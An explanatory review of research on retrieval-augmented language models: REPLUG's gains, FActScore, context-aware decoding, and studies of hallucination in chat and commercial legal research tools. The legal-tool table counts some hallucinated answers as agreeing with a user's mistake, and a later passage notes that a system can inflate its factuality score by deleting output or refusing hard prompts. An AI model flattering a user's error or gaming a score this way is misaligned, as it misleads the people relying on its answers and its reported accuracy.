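Shi and colleagues report most of their gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the changes in score. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

| Test and model | Alone | REPLUG | REPLUG LSR | Change with LSR | Relative gain |
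|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Codex | 68.3% | 71.4% | 71.8% | 3.5 points | 5.1% |
| Natural Questions, Codex | 40.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 4.9 points | 12.0% |
| TriviaQA, Codex | 73.6% | 76.8% | 77.3% | 3.7 points | 5.0% |
| The Pile, largest GPT-3 | 0.80 bits | 0.77 bits | 0.75 bits | −0.05 bits | 6.3% |

These are solid improvements for a method that doesn't change the model. On MMLU, they brought Codex close to Flan-PaLM, a model three times its size that scored 72.2. The smallest gain, 1.1 points, was in science and mathematics. The researchers suggest that retrieval may help with problem-solving, but such a small gain is weak evidence for this.

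Most of the gain on Natural Questions came from having documents at all. Other researchers had already given Codex ten Contriever documents in a single prompt, and it scored 44.2. REPLUG, with its separate passes, scored half a point higher, and training the retriever added another 0.8. Half a point is about 18 questions on the standard test set of 3,610. The two experiments may also have differed in other ways. The results are good evidence for retrieval with a frozen model, but much weaker evidence for REPLUG's way of combining documents.

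Averaging several predictions can improve accuracy even when the inputs add nothing, so the researchers ran a control with random documents. GPT-3 Curie's predictions on the Pile got worse with random documents and better with retrieved ones, so the gain came from the documents' content. Predictions kept improving as the researchers added more retrieved documents, although ten gave most of the benefit. Some of the retrieved content may have been close to the test text, because the store came from the Pile's training data and the researchers relied on the Pile's own removal of duplicates.

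REPLUG also helped models of very different sizes. On Wikitext-103, it lowered perplexity by 6.9 per cent for the smallest version of OPT, a family of open models, and by 5.6 per cent for a version with 66 billion parameters. The small difference suggests that the larger model had not already stored everything the retrieved documents contained.

The researchers looked through examples in which retrieval had improved predictions and noticed that many involved rare names. In one, GPT-2 continued a text mentioning the Chinese poet Li Bai. A retrieved document improved perplexity by 15 per cent on the name and by 5 per cent on the word "greatest", with smaller changes elsewhere. kNN-LM had been built on the same expectation that retrieval would help with rare facts. But this is a single example from cases where REPLUG had already succeeded, so it illustrates that explanation without testing it.

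### Hallucination and updating

Shi and colleagues write that retrieval works by "potentially reducing hallucination", and they are right to say "potentially", because they report no hallucination rate. In their tests, a model predicts existing text, chooses among four options or gives a short answer. None had people check longer writing, as the RAG paper's quiz-clue test did. More correct short answers are encouraging, but they don't show how often the system invents something when the documents don't help.

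The prompts don't confine the model to the documents either. In one worked question-answering example, the passage describes an early stage of a wrestling tournament and never names Braun Strowman, the winner given as the correct answer. In another, the question is about when *Beauty and the Beast* is set, but the passage is about its release dates. Such examples encourage the model to use its parametric memory when the document lacks the answer. That may raise the score, but it also obscures where an answer came from, which the researchers concede is a weakness of REPLUG.

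The REPLUG researchers also did not repeat RAG's experiment of swapping one index for another. In *Efficient & Scalable NLP through Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, a talk that presents REPLUG, Yih lists easy updating without retraining among the general advantages of retrieval. REPLUG's design should allow this, but the question-answering and MMLU tests always used a Wikipedia copy from December 2018. One MMLU question in the paper asks which country produced the most solar energy in 2019, and the retrieved passage gives Japanese figures from 2017. A newer copy might have contained the answer, and comparing results from the two copies would have been a useful test. Codex also had far more knowledge in its weights than BART, so RAG's success with a new index doesn't guarantee the same result for REPLUG.

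The abstract of the 2024 conference version, available on Mike Lewis's ACL Anthology page, repeats the gains on MMLU and the Pile and announces the code release. It includes no results on hallucination or updating.

### What has lasted

The simplest part of REPLUG has lasted. Systems still use a separate retriever to find text and put it in the prompt of a language model that hasn't been retrained for the purpose. Several other groups were giving GPT-3 retrieved documents at about the same time as REPLUG. Running a separate pass for each document, as REPLUG does, is much less common. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe the standard arrangement as many documents joined in one long prompt. Context windows are now long enough to allow this, and Corallo and Papotti put up to 90 documents in a single prompt in their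 own experiments.

The amount of computation is probably another reason. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) notes that averaging the predictions of several language models is often considered to take too much computation for practical use, because every model has to process every token. REPLUG uses only one model but runs it once for each document, so the number of passes grows in the same way.

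Later work by Corallo and Papotti also runs the model once per document, but it saves the model's processing of each document in advance and takes the next token from whichever document supports it most strongly, instead of averaging. It compares each pass with one that has no document, a technique related to context-aware decoding, the subject of a paper Mike Lewis co-wrote. The version using scores from a dense retriever beat a single long prompt in 11 of 16 comparisons. Without relevance scores, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 85 to 52 per cent for one model and from 81 to 71 for another. This suggests that REPLUG's nearly equal weights may have limited its performance, although a bad document does more harm to a method that picks one document at each step than to a method that averages.

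REPLUG also requires more access to a black-box model than its name implies. Averaging requires the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and training the retriever requires the probability of user-supplied text. Corallo and Papotti warn that their method can't run directly on models whose interfaces return only the chosen tokens, or probabilities for just a few candidates. REPLUG's averaging can't run on chosen tokens alone either, but a few probabilities allow an approximation, which should work best for multiple-choice questions, where only a few tokens matter. Even with full probabilities, a 100-token answer based on ten documents would take about 1,000 requests if the interface handled one pass at a time. Putting the documents in a single prompt takes one request and works with any model that accepts text.

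## Later tests of whether retrieval reduces hallucination and keeps answers current

Neither the RAG paper nor the REPLUG paper reported how often its system hallucinated. Later studies counted false or unsupported statements, and some traced their causes. The search may find nothing useful, or find a document that is wrong or out of date. Even when the search finds a good document, the model may ignore it or add something the document doesn't support.

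Mike Lewis co-wrote two May 2023 papers on these problems, one on FActScore and one on context-aware decoding. The models they tested are now far out of date, so the papers mainly show how researchers understood the problems at the time.

### Counting the facts in a biography

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer says little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculated the share that a chosen source supports. If $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of facts in answer $y$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is the source, then

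$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}].$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count against it.

The researchers asked language models for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58.3 per cent of ChatGPT's claims and 71.5 per cent of those from PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. PerplexityAI could have reached 100 per cent by copying from the right Wikipedia page.

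These scores understate PerplexityAI's advantage in accuracy because irrelevant facts count as failures. Annotators labelled about 12 per cent of PerplexityAI's facts and 32 per cent of ChatGPT's as unsupported by Wikipedia. They labelled another 16 per cent of PerplexityAI's facts as irrelevant, often because it had copied search results that had little to do with the person. The two products also differed in ways other than search, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap.

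Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the answer. For example, PerplexityAI's biography of Glover Teixeira dated his American citizenship to November 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020. They attributed only one of the 30 to a search error.

Earlier studies of short answers had found that retrieval kept accuracy steady for rare subjects, but the score of PerplexityAI, which uses search, fell by half between the best-known and least-known people. In all the systems, facts near the end of a biography were less reliable than those near the start. Tests with short answers, such as most of those in the RAG and REPLUG papers, would not detect this decline.

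### When the model ignores a good document

A model that has learned an old fact thoroughly may repeat it even when the prompt contains a newer document. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's open model LLaMA a text stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA still answered "Two".

Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each token, once with the document $c$ and once without it. It then increases the probability of tokens that the document made more likely:

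$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding.

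Suppose the document lowers the probability of "Two" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of "Three" from 0.1 to 0.4, so "Two" is still more likely. With $\alpha$ at 1, each token's new weight is the square of its probability with the document, divided by its probability without it. The weights are 0.4 for "Two" and 1.6 for "Three", which normalize to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

The paper's main result is a 14.3 per cent relative gain in factuality for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its score on an automatic measure of whether news summaries agree with their articles rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The researchers supplied the right article each time, so the test measured how well the model used a document but did not cover retrieval.

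The effect was larger on a version of Natural Questions in which the document contains a randomly chosen wrong answer and the model is supposed to repeat it. LLaMA's score rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. Among OPT models, larger ones gained more on this test, perhaps because they rely more on what they have memorised.

This test rewards the model for repeating a false name, which is the method's main risk, because context-aware decoding cannot distinguish reliable documents from unreliable ones. It can also lower scores on unaltered documents, where the largest FLAN-T5 model dropped from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent. Researchers were still working on variants in 2026, including *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*.

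### When the search brings back the wrong material

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) at Facebook AI Research made an early direct count of hallucinations in RAG models in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They tested chat models on subjects that were not in the models' training conversations. Researchers from the lab judged 100 responses from each model and marked whether any part was factually wrong. Douwe Kiela, one of the paper's five authors, also co-wrote the RAG paper, so the test was not fully independent.

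BART without retrieval hallucinated in 68.2 per cent of responses. With five retrieved documents, the rate was 9.6 per cent for RAG-Sequence and 17.0 per cent for RAG-Token. This is much stronger evidence than the examples in the RAG paper, because all three systems used the same generator and the judges counted errors. But the judges found 71.2 per cent of RAG-Sequence's responses engaging, compared with 85.5 per cent of BART's.

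RAG-Token's hallucination rate rose to 21.5 per cent when it used 25 retrieved documents instead of five. For a version of Fusion-in-Decoder with a retriever trained in RAG, the same change raised the rate from 7.9 to 19.8 per cent. With only 100 responses, the first increase could be chance, but the second is less likely to be. Shuster and colleagues observed that models designed to combine information from several documents were more prone to hallucinate, which may also explain why RAG-Token did worse than RAG-Sequence.

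Searching is harder in law, where two passages can use similar words for unrelated ideas and a rule may apply in only one jurisdiction. Even so, Casetext, a legal technology company, said its assistant "does not make up facts", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims on three commercial tools. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions to suit a conclusion. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted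 as incomplete.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

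An answer could have more than one cause. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so the causes they assigned are informed judgements.

Lexis+ AI, made by LexisNexis, had the most trouble with retrieval. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case by another judge.

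The researchers also gave the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), in the legal web journal LLRX, gives GPT-4's hallucination rate as 43 per cent. Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4 as well, so comparing its 33 per cent rate with GPT-4's 43 per cent is the closest to a like-for-like comparison. The improvement is modest, though Westlaw's answers were also long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors.

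Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate in the table is low in large part because it seldom gave a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46 per cent of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44 per cent for Westlaw and 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI.

The researchers chose difficult questions to test the vendors' claims, so the results do not show how often the tools fail in everyday use. The results are also old, and *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), another LLRX article, advises reading the study with caution because it seems to cover earlier versions of the products.

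All these systems relied mainly on an initial search. Many newer "agentic" systems let the model decide when to search, read the results and search again with a different query. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of these systems, that a single search can't recover from a badly worded question or follow a lead from one document to another. Repeated searching addresses both problems, but they warn that an early hallucination can carry through the later steps.

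### When the document is wrong or out of date

A legal database has to keep old decisions alongside new ones, so updating it is harder than swapping RAG's index. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but the relevant passage described *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Adding the 2022 ruling to the database does not remove older text that describes *Casey* as current law.

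The benchmark *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, October 2026) measured how much bad documents affect more recent models. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote a short reference article stating the correct answer to each of 14,042 questions from MMLU, then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article. Some of these replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one but kept the authoritative tone, to imitate mistyped or outdated information.

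Five models each answered 700 of the questions, first with no documents and then with five retrieved from different parts of the collection. In the "mixed" condition, the search covered the whole collection, and about 79 per cent of the retrieved documents were damaged.

| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Wrong answer in documents | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
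| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

The first two columns compare five fairly recent models with and without retrieval. The newest, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026. The near-perfect scores with correct documents are an upper limit, because the articles were written from the answers, while a web search may not find a document that contains the answer. The gains may also be somewhat inflated. Oddly, Opus 4.6 scored lower without documents than the older Sonnet 4, and the scoring program may have misread some answers because it took the first letter from A to D that it found in each response.

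The wrong documents affected some models much more than others. Without documents, Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6, but its accuracy fell to 29.9 per cent when the documents were wrong. Opus 4.6 scored only about four points lower with wrong documents than with none. It made little difference how obvious the errors were meant to be, though Claude 3 Haiku set the levels of obviousness and no person checked them.

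These results partly support the claim that retrieval keeps answers current. All five models will take an answer from a document even when they would have answered wrongly without it. But most will take an outdated answer almost as readily, so the document store needs continual maintenance.

Opus 4.6's resistance to false documents may not help with updating either. Its score with wrong documents is close to its score with none, which suggests that it often kept to answers it had learned in training. That works for MMLU questions, whose answers mostly stay the same. But if a country has elected a new president since the model was trained, the old answer is wrong and the model should use the one in the document. RAGStress did not test facts that had changed.

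Yang and colleagues also conclude that models cope well with irrelevant documents, but their evidence is weak. They replaced the articles' content with filler that was supposed to be uninformative, and accuracy fell by at most five points. Yet Llama 3.1 8B averaged 94 per cent with these documents and only 42.3 per cent with no documents. The filler must often have revealed the answer, so this part of the benchmark is a poor test of how models perform when a search finds nothing useful.

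### When the answer goes beyond the document

A model can also retrieve the right document and misread it. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool, whose search results often looked relevant. In one case, its answer was that a court had recognised players' rights to content they created in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.

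RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people have checked against the passages the models received, measures this kind of error more directly. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) reports error rates for 5,767 answers to questions from MS-MARCO, the dataset the RAG paper used for its remarks on hallucination. At least one statement contradicted or went beyond the passages in 51.2 per cent of answers from the smallest Llama 2 model, 32.4 per cent from the largest, and 4.4 per cent from GPT-4. These models are several years old, but the range shows that the error rate depends heavily on the generator when the documents are the same.

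Shen also found that GPT-4's hallucinated answers resembled the passages more closely than its non-hallucinated ones did, which would make the errors harder to notice. This evidence is weak because the test set contained about six hallucinated answers.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared three ways to repair 916 RAGTruth answers that an automatic detector had flagged. The system split each answer into claims and had a language model check each one against the source. It then deleted the unsupported claims, replaced them with source text where possible, or tried to rewrite them.

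| | Answers judged hallucinated | Original text kept |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91.4% | 100% |
| Deletion | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Rewriting | 70.5% | 80.1% |

Llama-3.1-70B made the judgements in the table. With two other language models as judges, the size of the improvement differed, but the repairs ranked in the same order, with deletion first.

Deletion does better partly because a shorter answer has fewer statements that can be wrong. One answer said that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting kept the prison term. The system also edited 83.5 per cent of the answers in which human annotators had found no hallucination. The researchers didn't measure whether the repaired answers were still useful, so it is unclear how many of these edits made an answer worse.

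Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that developers can make a system's hallucination score look as good as they like if the system deletes enough of its output. FActScore has the same weakness, since a model can raise its score by refusing difficult prompts or giving fewer facts. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside it. In their comparison, PerplexityAI refused less often than ChatGPT and gave more facts per biography, so omission does not explain its higher score.

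### Is a lower error rate enough?

After the Stanford researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis released a new version and said "our promise is not perfection", only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations. A defender of retrieval can still argue that reducing errors is useful even if some remain, especially when readers can check the sources.

The evidence that retrieval reduces errors is strong when the documents are reliable and the comparison is with a model that has no documents. The conversation study provides the clearest evidence because it held the generator fixed. The benefit of checkable sources is less certain. In the FActScore study, 36.0 per cent of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had citations, and so did 37.6 per cent of its unsupported ones. Readers therefore had to open a citation to learn much about whether the sentence was true.

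Magesh and colleagues found many instances in which Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing a source. They suspect that the software suppresses links to cases marked as bad law, which would hide the source of the claims most likely to be false. When the tool does provide links, a lawyer still has to read each case and decide whether it supports the claim, which takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

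Magesh and colleagues accept that the tools may be valuable for starting a line of research, when a lawyer would be reading the cases anyway. Having to check the output is a much bigger drawback if the lawyer wants text that can go straight into a court filing.
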